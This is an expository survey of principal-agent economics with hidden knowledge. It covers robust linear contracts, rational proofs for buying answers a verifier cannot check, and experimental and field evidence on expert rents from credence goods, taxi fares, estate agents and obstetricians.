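An audit catches only the false claims that a principal knows how to look for. In nearly all the models so far, the principal has a complete list of what the agent might do and is unsure only which case it faces or which action the agent took. A principal that hires someone far more skilled than itself has no such list. Two bodies of theory study principals without one. In the first, the principal can measure the agent's output but does not know what methods the agent has. In the second, the principal buys answers that it could neither work out nor check.

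### A guarantee against unknown options

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) studies a principal that knows at least one action the agent can take, but not what other actions may be available. The principal doesn't know how likely these other actions are, so it judges each contract by the worst result they could produce. Economists call a contract chosen this way a robust contract. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the agent's pay can never fall below zero.

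Suppose the agent has a known option that produces output worth f on average and costs it c. If the principal pays a share α of output, the agent can be sure of αf − c. Anything it chooses to do instead must earn it at least as much, so the principal's payments average at least αf − c. For each unit it pays out, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. It therefore keeps at least

(1 − α)/α × (αf − c) = f + c − αf − c/α.

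This is largest when α = √(c/f), which gives a guarantee of (√f − √c)².

With f = 100 and c = 4, the best share is 20%. The known option earns the agent 16 after its cost, so any option it prefers must bring it at least 16 in pay. The principal keeps four times what it pays, so it gets at least 64. The first best, counting only the known option, is 96. Unlike the earlier bounds that worsen as the number of actions grows, this guarantee does not depend on how many unknown options the agent has.

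| Agent's share | Agent earns from the known option | Principal keeps if the agent takes it | Principal's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 54 |
| 20% | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| 50% | 46 | 50 | 46 |
| 90% | 86 | 10 | 9.6 |

A principal that was sure the agent could only take the known option or do nothing would offer a 4% share. At that share the agent gains nothing from the known option, so it would prefer any free option with even a tiny output. At 20%, the worst case for the principal is that the agent has a free way to produce just over 80, which leaves the principal with about 64.

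A bonus protects the principal less well than a share does. Suppose the known option produces 50 or 150 with equal odds. A bonus of 40 for an output of 150 costs the principal 20 on average, the same as a 20% share, and the agent again earns 16. But the agent might also have a free method that produces 150 with a 40% chance and nothing otherwise. That method would also earn the agent 16, but would leave the principal only 44. Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best share does. The principal knows for certain only how much the agent can earn, and a share is the most effective way to turn that into a guaranteed minimum return for itself.

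Paying the agent a share of output guarantees the principal a minimum payoff, but an unknown action that benefits the agent can still leave the principal worse off. If the agent has a free option that produces 85, taking it would raise the agent's payoff from 16 to 17 and lower the principal's from 80 to 68. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the result when it concludes that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal.

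The guarantee is also a fixed amount, not a fraction of what a very capable agent could achieve. Suppose the agent has an option, unknown to the principal, that produces 1,000 at a cost of 190. The first-best surplus is then 810, but the agent would net only 10 from a 20% share, so it uses the known option and the principal keeps 80. If the cost were 150, the agent would net 50 and the principal would keep 800. A wider capability gap never lowers the guarantee in this model, but it can greatly increase distortion.

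### What the principal has to know

The guarantee is good only if the known option costs little compared with what it produces. In the table below, f stays at 100 while the cost rises. The last column shows the result when the principal draws the share at random and announces it before the agent starts work, a refinement from *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

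| Cost of the known option | First best from that option | Best fixed share | Guarantee with a fixed share | Guarantee with a random share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 96 | 20% | 64 | 73 |
| 25 | 75 | 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 81 | 19 | 90% | 1 | 4.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5% | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the principal picks the agent's share at random between 0 and 27%. This helps because no single option is the worst for the principal at every share. For example, an option that produces 80 at no cost to the agent is the worst case at a share of 20%. At 25% the agent would choose the known option instead, and at 10% the principal would keep 72 of the 80.

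Kambhampati and colleagues prove that randomizing can multiply the guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor as the known option comes closer to not being worth doing, but the amounts at stake also shrink. In the last row, randomizing multiplies the guarantee by about 50 and still secures only 13% of a gain of 1. Randomizing also has no value if the agent's options can depend on the share drawn. If the agent could invent a new option after hearing its share, the principal's guarantee would fall back to Carroll's figure.

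Carroll shows that offering a menu of contracts, the main tool of screening theory, does not improve the principal's guarantee, even though a principal that learned the agent's full list of options could secure strictly more. Kambhampati and colleagues show that this remains true when the principal randomizes over menus.

A principal that hires repeatedly might learn what agents can do. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, Liu (2022) considers a principal that hires a series of specialists and sees which action each chooses. Paying a share of output is still best, whether or not the agents all have the same options. If later agents have options that earlier ones lacked, the principal should start with a larger share than it would for a single hire, because a larger share makes it harder for valuable options to stay hidden. If all the agents have the same options, it should start with a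 smaller share, because the principal also learns from each choice which tempting options do not exist. Liu assumes that the principal observes both the average output and the cost of the chosen action, which is a lot to expect when the principal knows much less than the agent.

The principal also has to be right about the known option. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) examines a principal that mistakes the options an agent has shown it for the full list. If this principal cannot verify costs, an agent that can produce output worth 100 at a cost of 4 can claim that its cost is 100, be paid 100, and keep the entire gain of 96. If the principal can verify costs, the agent can still hide its easier methods and secure at least 37% of the first best. Carroll's principal knows that its list is incomplete, but a false cost would hurt it too.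 If an agent convinced it that a job with output worth 100 cost 81 instead of 4, it would offer the agent a 90% share and keep 10 instead of 80.

The party that signs the contract may also pass the work to someone else. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) consider a supervisor who hires the worker. They find that whether a share of output is still the best contract depends mainly on a condition they call responsiveness. Under this condition, if a new contract pays at least as much for everything the other side might have done under the old one, and no more for something it would not have done, it still will not do that thing. The condition holds if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or knows more than the principal but suspects there is more to know. It fails if the supervisor knows only what the principal knows and also plans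 for the worst, and a share of output may then no longer be the best contract.

### Harm, theft and faked output

In these examples the worst possible output is zero. Suppose an unknown option could do harm and lower output to as little as −L. Carroll notes that the principal should then pay the agent a share of output measured from −L, so that the agent gets nothing only in the worst outcome. With the same known option, the guarantee becomes f + c − 2√(c(f + L)).

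| Worst possible harm (L) | Best share of output above −L | Pay for an output of 100 | Pay for an output of 0 | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 64 |
| 100 | 14% | 28 | 14 | 47 |
| 300 | 10% | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 576 | 7.7% | 52 | 44 | 0 |

When the worst possible harm is 300, the principal pays the agent 30 for producing nothing, because the agent could have caused that harm instead. Even so, the agent might have a free but careless method that produces 100 with 90% probability and −300 otherwise. This method would earn the agent 36 on average, the same as the known option after its cost, and the principal would average only 24.

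Once the possible harm exceeds 576, no contract guarantees the principal as much as leaving the work undone. In general the limit is (f − c)²/4c, so a principal can tolerate more potential harm when good work is worth more and costs less, but never an unlimited amount. Above the limit, hiring the agent may still turn out well, but payment alone cannot rule out a bad outcome.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent could profit from misconduct in ways the principal does not control. If some unknown action might give the agent a private benefit of up to g, the principal must treat the cost of good work as c + g. With a possible benefit of 21, the best share rises to 50% and the guarantee falls from 64 to 25. With a possible benefit of 96, the guarantee is zero. Carroll therefore warns that the model does not suit an agent that might steal all the output.

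The guarantee disappears if the agent might be able to fake output. Suppose it has a free way to make worthless work look like an output of slightly more than 80. At a 20% share, it would prefer this to the known option, and the principal would pay it just over 16 for nothing. Any contract generous enough to motivate real work can be exploited in the same way, so the only sure protection is not to hire the agent. A share of output therefore protects a principal that cannot understand the agent's methods only if the principal can tell good results from bad.

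Rare disasters are expensive to prevent through pay, even when the principal can recognise them and knows every option. Suppose a precaution costs the agent 1 a year and halves the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. By the earlier formula for careful work, a principal that cannot fine the agent must offer a bonus of 1/(0.99 − 0.98) = 100 for each year without an accident. The precaution is worth taking if an accident causes more than 100 in damage, but the principal will pay for it only if the damage exceeds 9,900.

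If the same precaution halves a risk of 1 in 10,000, the bonus has to be 20,000. The precaution is then worth its cost if an accident would do more than 20,000 in damage, but the principal gains by paying the bonus only if the damage would exceed about 400 million. The agent's rent therefore rises as accidents become rarer.

Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008) studied how to motivate an agent to prevent large, infrequent losses. In their slides, *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, they say that hospitals, banks and firms that handle industrial hazards all face this problem. The completed paper, *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, finds that the best long-term contract suspends the agent's pay after a loss, allows the business to grow only after a long enough period without one, and shrinks it if losses accumulate. These penalties can replace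 fines only if the business survives the first accident.

### Paying for answers the principal cannot check

A principal that wants an answer to a hard question rather than a product may be unable to measure the result at all. Computer scientists have approached this case through scoring rules, which pay a forecaster based on the forecast and the actual outcome. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if an honest forecast earns more on average than any other.

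Many natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and earns q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not, where q is the forecast probability. An honest forecast earns 0.58 on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. Brier's quadratic rule corrects this. One version pays 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it does not. The honest forecast then earns 0.79 on average, a forecast of 80% earns 0.78, and a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. A forecast that differs from the forecaster's belief by e always lowers average earnings by e².

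Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, used this rule to let a verifier with limited computing power buy correct answers from a prover with unlimited power. In their main example, the verifier has a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and wants to know how many of the 2^n possible settings make the formula true. It can quickly test any one setting, but it can't test them all when n is large.

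The prover states how many settings pass a test. The verifier tests one randomly chosen setting and pays the prover as if the fraction implied by its count were a forecast of the result. Since the prover knows the true count, it earns the most on average by stating it. The verifier accepts the count without checking it. Azar and Micali point out that the prover need not want money, since any process that selects the output with the highest expected reward would behave the same way.

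A weak principal can sometimes learn more from a strong agent by paying it. In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover and rarely accepts a false claim. Azar and Micali show that, in a fixed number of rounds, a verifier who pays the prover can settle problems that ordinary interactive proofs cannot, under standard assumptions about how hard these problems are. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, both methods settle exactly the same problems.

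### How small the reward for accuracy can be

The theorem requires the prover to care about any difference in reward, however tiny. The prover loses 1% of the budget for an error of 10 percentage points and almost nothing for small errors.

| Error in the stated fraction | Share of the budget lost | Budget needed to outweigh one cent of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percentage points | 1 in 100 | $1 |
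| 1 percentage point | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1 million | $10,000 |
| A count off by one, with n = 20 | About 1 in 10^12 | About $11 billion |

The verifier must pay out most of this budget rather than hold it in reserve as a threat. Under the quadratic rule, an honest prover earns at least three-quarters of it on average. In the last row, the verifier would therefore pay more than $8 billion, nearly all of it agency rent, to secure one cent's worth of care.

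The verifier could also estimate the fraction itself. Testing 100 random settings would typically bring it within about 5 percentage points, and with 20 variables it could test all of the roughly one million settings. Halving its sampling error would take four times as many tests, and halving the smallest error the agent would find worth a given effort to correct would take four times the budget. The payment scheme is therefore affordable mostly for rough answers that the verifier could get by sampling. It is more useful than sampling when n is large and the verifier needs the exact count, but the required budget then quadruples with each added variable.

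Asking several questions in turn makes the problem worse, because a prover might give a false answer now to earn more from a later question. Azar and Micali prevent this by keeping the total of all later rewards below the least the prover could lose by lying on the current question. With 20 variables, the reward for a second question would be about a trillionth of the reward for the first, and a prover whose second count was off by one would lose about one part in 10^24 of the budget.

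Later work found schemes with much larger penalties for some kinds of question. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) measure a scheme by its utility gap, a number u such that a prover who answers wrongly loses more than 1/u of the budget. A small u means a large penalty.

One of their schemes covers questions about whether a solution exists, where the verifier could check a solution if given one. The prover receives half the budget for answering "no". If it answers "yes", it must supply a proof, and it receives the whole budget if the proof passes and nothing if it fails. When a solution exists, an honest prover therefore earns twice what it would for answering "no". When none exists, a false "yes" passes at most a third of the time, so it earns at most a third of the budget on average, less than the half paid for "no". A wrong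 answer loses the prover at least a sixth of the budget on average, so a budget of 6 cents is enough to offset one cent of effort. For 100 such questions, with the budget spread evenly among them, the verifier needs $6.

This scheme is strong because the verifier can check the solution. Chen and colleagues show that if the prover's best expected pay is noticeably higher whenever the true answer is yes than whenever it is no, the verifier can convert the scheme into an ordinary interactive proof with no payments. Their schemes with large penalties also cover a narrower class of problems than the counting problems that Azar and Micali's method can handle. A principal that wants strong incentives for accuracy is therefore largely limited to questions whose answers it can at least partly check.

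All these schemes assume that the prover cares only about its reward. The verifier has to pay more when the prover also gains from how the verifier uses the answer. Suppose the budget in the counting scheme is $1,000, and the prover gains $1 for every percentage point it adds to the true fraction. The prover does best by overstating the fraction by 5 points, which gains it $5 and costs it $2.50 in expected reward. The verifier would need a budget of $5,000 to reduce the overstatement to 1 point.

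The verifier can need a much larger budget if a decision depends on the answer. Suppose the true fraction is 45%, the verifier will approve a project if the reported fraction is at least 50%, and approval is worth $1 million to the prover. Overstating the fraction by 5 percentage points costs the prover 0.25% of the budget, so the budget must exceed $400 million to make honesty more profitable than lying. The required budget grows in proportion to the value of approval to the prover.

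## Experiments with human experts and their clients

The schemes for buying answers assume that an agent responds to any difference in reward, however small. Screening models likewise assume that an agent accepts any deal slightly better than refusing, but people often turn such deals down. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players often refuse very unequal splits, and proposers offer 30 to 40% on average. An experiment on hidden knowledge has to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of these refusals.

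### Do sellers screen their buyers?

*Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2013) reports an experiment with 954 students in Cologne. A seller with no costs could offer a buyer a better good, A, a worse good, B, or a choice between them. Each pair dealt only once. Half the buyers valued the goods highly and half did not. In some sessions only the buyers knew their type, and in others the sellers knew it too.

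High-value buyers valued A at 100 and B at 40. In one version, low-value buyers valued A at 40 and B at 30. In theory, the seller should then charge 90 for A and 30 for B. High-value buyers would buy A and earn a rent of 10, the same as they would get from B. Low-value buyers would buy B, which wastes a gain of 10. In the other version, low-value buyers valued A at 70. The seller should sell A to everyone for 70, which leaves high-value buyers a rent of 30 and wastes nothing.

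Most sellers chose the right kind of offer. In the first version, 71% offered both goods, and 89% of those offers gave each kind of buyer a reason to choose the good meant for them. In the second version, only 37% offered both.

The prices, however, were much lower than predicted. In the first version, sellers who did not know the buyer's value asked 57 for A on average instead of the predicted 90. But even sellers who knew that the buyer valued A at 100 asked only 69. High-value buyers therefore earned a lot for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. Comparing sessions in which sellers did and did not know the buyer's value isolates the part of their earnings that came from hidden knowledge.

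| Effect of hiding the buyer's value | Predicted, low-value buyers value A at 40 | Observed | Predicted, low-value buyers value A at 70 | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in a high-value buyer's earnings | 10 | 9.8 | 30 | 14.6 |
| Gain lost with a low-value buyer | 10 | 9.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Fall in the seller's average earnings | 10 | 6.1 | 15 | −1.3 |

In the first version, the rent and the distortion were close to the predictions. In the second, the rent was half the predicted size, the lost gain of 3.6 was not statistically significant, and sellers did no worse when they did not know the buyer's value. This was because sellers who knew that a buyer valued A at 100 often asked too much. More than a third of them charged over 70, and these buyers refused 21% of all their offers. Uninformed sellers rarely charged over 70, and high-value buyers refused only 7% of their offers.

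*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports a similar drawback of information in a bargaining experiment. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain from a deal, but it could also backfire by encouraging people to take more risks.

To find out whether sellers charged too little by mistake, Hoppe and Schmitz replaced the buyers with a computer and told sellers that it would accept any profitable offer. Prices rose sharply. In the first version, 46% of menus were within two units of the best prices, whereas only one seller had come that close with human buyers. Sellers' average earnings rose from 30 to 45 in that version and from 45 to 63 in the second. An artificial agent that cared only about its own payoff might therefore leave its principal with more than a person with the same private knowledge would.

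The buyers' dislike of unequal deals was fairly mild. Hoppe and Schmitz estimate that a typical buyer would refuse to pay more than about 92% of what a good was worth to them. Estimates from ultimatum games imply a limit nearer 69%. The stakes were also small, since a rent of 10 was worth €1.20.

### What refusals and competition do to rents

Refusals can raise rents even for agents who would have accepted less. In *Hidden information, bargaining power, and efficiency* (Cabrales, Charness and Villeval, 2011), 158 students in Lyon played 40 rounds as principals or agents, with new partners each round. Half the agents had high ability, which lowered their cost of effort, and only the agents knew their own ability. The principal chose one of six menus, each with a high-effort and a low-effort contract. The agent then picked one of the two contracts or refused both, and a refusal gave each side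 125 points.

With one agent per principal, the theoretically optimal menu offered a high-ability agent 210 points and a low-ability agent 145. Low-ability agents refused it 39% of the time, giving up 20 points to deny the principal 210. A more generous menu offered them 160, and they refused it only 17% of the time. This menu also offered high-ability agents 260, so their rent rose from 85 to 135. Principals still earned more from it, averaging 392 points compared with 334 from the theoretically optimal menu. They chose the more generous menu 45% of the time overall and 55% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

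When three agents competed for each job, low-ability agents refused the menu recommended for a single agent only 15% of the time, and every principal found someone willing to work. The principals could also offer much less. On the two least generous menus, high-ability agents earned slightly more from the low-effort contract, but 64% of those who accepted chose the high-effort contract to improve their chance of being hired. That share rose from 58% in the first half of the experiment to 73% in the second.

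| Market | Average combined payoff per match | Share of hired agents with high ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent per principal | 538 | 57% |
| Three agents per principal | 699 | 81% |
| Two principals per agent | 590 | 50% |

Competition between agents produced the largest gains per match, partly because principals hired more of the able agents. These gains exclude agents who found no work. Principals in this market were also more generous than theory predicts. Only 34% of their offers were the menus predicted for three competing agents, and 54% were the menu predicted for one agent.

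When two principals competed for one agent, the agent gained instead. The most generous menu, which paid a high-ability agent 385 and the principal 250, made up 61% of offers in the last 20 rounds.

### When only the seller can judge the work

The principals in Lyon could see how much effort they were buying, but a car owner often cannot tell whether a repair was necessary, or even whether the garage did it. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. The seller can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or billing for work it has not done (overcharging).

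Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, created an experimental market with 936 students. Each customer had a minor or a major problem, with equal odds, and only the seller could tell which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and a major one 6. The customer gained 10 from a treatment that solved the problem and nothing from one that did not. Sellers set a price for each treatment, and each side got 1.6 if they did not trade.

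Some markets had a liability rule, which required sellers to solve the customer's problem, and some had a verifiability rule, which let sellers bill only for the treatment they provided. Theory predicts that without either rule the market will collapse, because every seller would provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one. Either rule alone should be enough to achieve the full possible gain.

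| Rules | Customers who traded | Share of possible gain achieved | Major problems undertreated | Minor treatments overcharged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability barely helped. Verifiability should have led sellers to charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, so that they made 4 on either and had no reason to choose the wrong one. Only about 4% of price offers had equal margins. The most common prices were 6 and 8. These split the gains evenly if the seller is honest, but the seller earns 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one.

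Even sellers who earned the same margin on both treatments gave the major treatment to 40% of customers with minor problems. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' dislike of being worse off than the customer. For example, when the minor treatment is priced at 4 and the major one at 8, the seller makes 2 either way, but the customer gains 6 from the minor treatment and only 2 from the major one.

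Without either rule, the market did better than predicted because some sellers were honest. Slightly more than a quarter of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and about as many always provided the minor treatment and charged for the major one. Customers still earned only 1.0 on average, so they would have done better to stay out. They learned this slowly, because those with minor problems could not be undertreated. In the round after a good result, 57% of customers traded, compared with 32% after being undertreated.

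In some sessions, Dulleck and colleagues also let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and in others they let customers choose among four competing sellers.

| Market | Undertreatment with neither rule | Undertreatment with verifiability | Gain achieved with neither rule | Gain achieved with verifiability | Gain achieved with liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One anonymous seller | 53% | 60% | 18% | 16% | 84% |
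| One recognisable seller | 56% | 38% | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| Four anonymous sellers | 73% | 53% | 13% | 34% | 92% |
| Four recognisable sellers | 64% | 36% | 14% | 46% | 96% |

Undertreatment fell significantly below its level in the one-seller market only when verifiability, competition and recognisable sellers were combined, and even then more than a third of customers with major problems were undertreated. With neither rule, making sellers recognisable reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% but did not improve treatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation matters more when customers always find out when they have been cheated, as they did in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran.

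Competition mostly lowered prices. With liability, it reduced sellers' average profit from 3.4 to 1.2, less than they would have made by not trading, and raised customers' earnings from 2.1 to 4.6. Sellers overcharged almost as often as before, but the overcharging did little harm because prices were low. With neither rule, competition brought in more customers but did not make sellers treat them better.

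In *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, Rasch and Waibel (2015) used the German Automobile Association's checks on garages and reached a different conclusion, finding that stronger competition reduced the incentive to cheat. They controlled for the garages' competence, finances and concern for reputation, but did not assign garages to more or less competitive markets, so other differences between those markets could explain part of the result.

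The liability rule in the laboratory was also stronger than any real one, because the software did not let sellers undertreat. A court would have to establish that the treatment had failed, and Dulleck and colleagues note that this is hard when, for example, a patient says they are still in pain. The experiment therefore measures the value of guaranteeing adequate work, but not the cost of enforcing that guarantee. Sellers diagnosed every problem correctly at no cost, so the experiment cannot show how cheating changes as experts become more skilled.

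### Taxi rides in Athens

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell a dishonest expert from a cautious or incompetent one. Taxi rides largely avoid this problem because a GPS record shows whether the driver took a detour. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) used taxi rides to measure how much drivers exploit a passenger's ignorance.

Undercover passengers took taxis from the same place to the same destination, a minute or two apart. One named the destination in Greek. Another did the same but added that he did not know the city. A third named the destination and said he did not know the city, both in English. Because Greece sets taxi fares nationally, drivers would expect a Greek visitor to know the fare rules but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither.

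*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), a summary of results from 348 taxi rides, reports that drivers took detours about twice as long when passengers said they did not know the city. Most drivers were honest, but about a fifth of the foreigners paid too much for the distance travelled, compared with around 5% of the others. The published study estimates that not knowing the fare rules raised the chance of being overcharged by about 15 percentage points.

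The detours cost passengers little. An earlier version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) covered 174 rides averaging 12.9 kilometres, of which 1 kilometre was unnecessary. If detours were twice as long for the two-thirds of passengers who said they did not know the city, their ignorance added about 0.6 kilometres to each of their rides, or 40 cents to a fare of roughly €10. The earlier version also found that drivers cheated richer-looking passengers more, but this effect disappeared in the larger published study. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2018) found detours of a similar size in records of ordinary trips, about 7% on airport routes.

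Because the rides were otherwise nearly identical, the differences can be attributed to what the passengers appeared to know. But a driver knows only a little more than a passenger, who can check the route on a phone. The fare is small, and the driver and passenger are unlikely to meet again. The experiment cannot show how a surgeon or an engineer would treat a client who understands almost nothing about the work, or whether a long relationship would restrain the expert.

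A taxi passenger whose employer covers the fare has less reason to check it, and a driver who expects this can charge more. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this in Athens in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, using passengers who all said they did not know the city. Quartz reported that in half of the 400 rides the passenger also asked for a receipt and said that an employer would pay. These passengers were 17% more likely to be overcharged, and their fares were 7% higher.

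## Rents measured in markets, regulation and executive pay

The researchers in Athens controlled how much each passenger appeared to know. Nobody does this in ordinary markets, but some clients are experts themselves. If they do better than other clients, the difference is one measure of how much the others lose by knowing less. The main difficulty with this comparison is that experts also differ from other clients in their wealth, tastes and property.

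### Estate agents who sell their own homes

An estate agent usually gets a small percentage of the sale price. Suppose the agent keeps 1.5%, and could get $7,400 more for a client's $200,000 house by waiting for a better offer. Waiting would earn the agent only $111, so the agent may advise the client to accept the current offer. An agent selling their own house would keep the whole $7,400.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that real-estate agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more than other houses with similar recorded features and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the extra wait costs the owner about 0.13% of the price. The gap between agents' houses and others was wider where agents had a larger information advantage, and it shrank as the internet gave sellers access to listings.

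Most of this loss is distortion. In the example, the client loses $7,400, while the agent gives up $111 in commission and saves only time and trouble.

The comparison is misleading if agents' own houses are better than their clients', and Levitt and Syverson warned that they might be, in ways that are hard to measure. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, tried to measure these differences using the descriptions that agents write for listings in Atlanta and Phoenix. Levitt and Syverson had used a list of 61 words and phrases, including subjective ones such as "fantastic". Liu and colleagues instead used an algorithm to select the words that best predicted either a house's price or whether an agent owned it, which gave about 600 words for each city. They found that agents' own houses were more likely to have small improvements such as new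 paint and new appliances.

| City | Houses compared within the same | Agents' premium without the descriptions | Agents' premium with the descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | Zip code | 3.3% | Not statistically significant |
| Atlanta | Census tract | 3.3% | 1.7%, not statistically significant |
| Phoenix | Zip code | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Phoenix | Census tract | 3.6% | 1.5% |

When Liu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the houses, the premium went back to its original size. The drop therefore comes from the information about each house in its description, not merely from adding hundreds of variables.

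They conclude that agents do not necessarily sell their own houses for more than comparable ones. That is a fair reading of the Atlanta results, which are imprecise. The census-tract estimate of 1.7% is about the same as the one for Phoenix, and is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the original 3.3%. The correction may also remove part of the effect being measured. If agents know that new appliances pay for themselves and don't tell their clients, part of the value of that knowledge will show up in how well their own houses are presented.

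*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* finds a similar figure with different data. Sellers with an estate agent's licence got about 1.6%, or $3,200, more for their homes than other sellers. Spouses, siblings and parents of licence holders got about the same premium. The premium was larger when the seller had training in property valuation and smaller where public records were informative, as one would expect if knowledge is the cause. Part of it seems to come from choosing a better time to sell.

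A loss of 1.6% of the price may be a much larger share of the gain from hiring an agent. On a $200,000 house, the loss is $3,200, which is 16% of the first-best gain if a perfectly loyal agent would leave the owner $20,000 better off than selling alone, and 64% if the agent would add only $5,000. These comparisons don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they leave out owners who sell without an agent.

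The trend in the premium is unclear. Liu and colleagues expected websites such as Zillow to have reduced agents' advantage, but in both cities the uncorrected premium was higher at the end of their data than at the start. In their strictest comparison for Phoenix, which also used the descriptions, the premium was significant during the housing boom and the later recovery, but not in 2000–2003 or 2007–2009. Market conditions may therefore matter as much as the availability of information.

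### Doctors who give birth

A patient in labour usually cannot judge an obstetrician's recommendation of a caesarean section or get a second opinion. In the United States, obstetricians typically earn about $380 to $500 more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and the operation takes less time on average. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were doctors with other mothers from educated families. Their California data covered 582,528 first births from 1996 to 2005, including 3,286 to doctors.

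In most hospitals, mothers who were doctors were 2.1 percentage points, or about 7%, less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers of similar age, background and health. Almost all of the difference came from caesareans performed after labour began. The two groups were equally likely to have a planned caesarean, so the gap does not reflect a stronger preference among doctors for vaginal birth.

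Doctors might also choose better hospitals or more cautious obstetricians. Comparing mothers within the same hospital reduced the gap in unplanned caesareans from 11% to 9%. In Texas, where birth records name the attending doctor, doctors were still 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician.

The Texas records give most parents' specialties, which helps to test whether obstetricians treat doctors differently because they respect colleagues more or fear that they are more likely to sue. Mothers who were doctors in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points below those of other mothers. For doctors in less relevant fields, the gap was only about 1 point. An obstetrician who was merely deferring to a fellow doctor would have little reason to treat the two groups differently.

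The strongest test uses hospitals where the incentive is reversed because caesareans cost them money. These Californian hospitals belong to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that bears the cost of the care and pays nearly all its doctors a salary.

| Share of births by caesarean | Mothers who are doctors | Other mothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMO-owned hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% |
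| Other hospitals | 27.4% | 29.1% |

After adjusting for the mothers' health and background, Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who were not doctors were almost 5 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean in the HMO's hospitals than in other hospitals, while doctors were about equally likely to have one in both. The obstetrician's incentives thus affected only the patients who could not check the advice. But only 520 of the doctors gave birth in the HMO's hospitals, and mothers chose their insurer. The pattern held among mothers who used the hospital nearest their home, though the estimates were less precise because that group included so few doctors.

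Outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were doctors also had fewer infections and fewer serious tears than other mothers, and their babies did no worse. Among mothers who were not doctors, serious tears and heavy bleeding were more common in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere. Removing the payment for surgery therefore did not give uninformed patients the same care as informed ones. It may have led to too few operations instead of too many, although some mothers might accept the added risk of tears and bleeding to avoid surgery.

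As with houses, the agent's gain is a poor guide to the client's loss. Obstetricians gain only $8 to $11 per birth from the extra operations, based on an additional 2.1 caesareans per 100 births at $380 to $500 each. Yet mothers who were doctors had hospital charges 2.6% lower than other mothers at the same hospital. Johnson and Rehavi calculate that a similar reduction for all American births would cut charges by $2 billion a year, although insurers pay much less than the listed charges.

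### How to infer a rent from a contract

Comparing informed and uninformed clients shows how ignorance affects price or treatment, but not how much of the possible gain the principal keeps. To measure that share, researchers need to know the agent's costs, which only the agent sees. Researchers can often infer these costs from how the agent responds to pay.

An interviewer might receive €20 for each household that completes a survey and get answers from 80% of the households on her list. She could raise this rate by making more visits, so she presumably stopped because the effort of gaining another percentage point would have cost her about as much as the 20 cents per household on her list that it earned. If the bonus rises to €23 and she then reaches 83%, an extra point at that level must cost her about 23 cents per household. By observing her response to enough different bonuses, researchers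 can draw her cost curve and calculate the total cost of her effort. Her rent is her pay minus that cost and the value of her outside option.

Interviewers also differ in their hidden costs. If their ranking stays the same when the bonus changes, researchers can match them by rank under the old and new bonuses and see how each kind responds. They can then use the differences between interviewers on the same bonus to infer how widely hidden costs vary. From that distribution, they can use screening theory to work out the best possible contract and what the principal would keep if it could see every cost.

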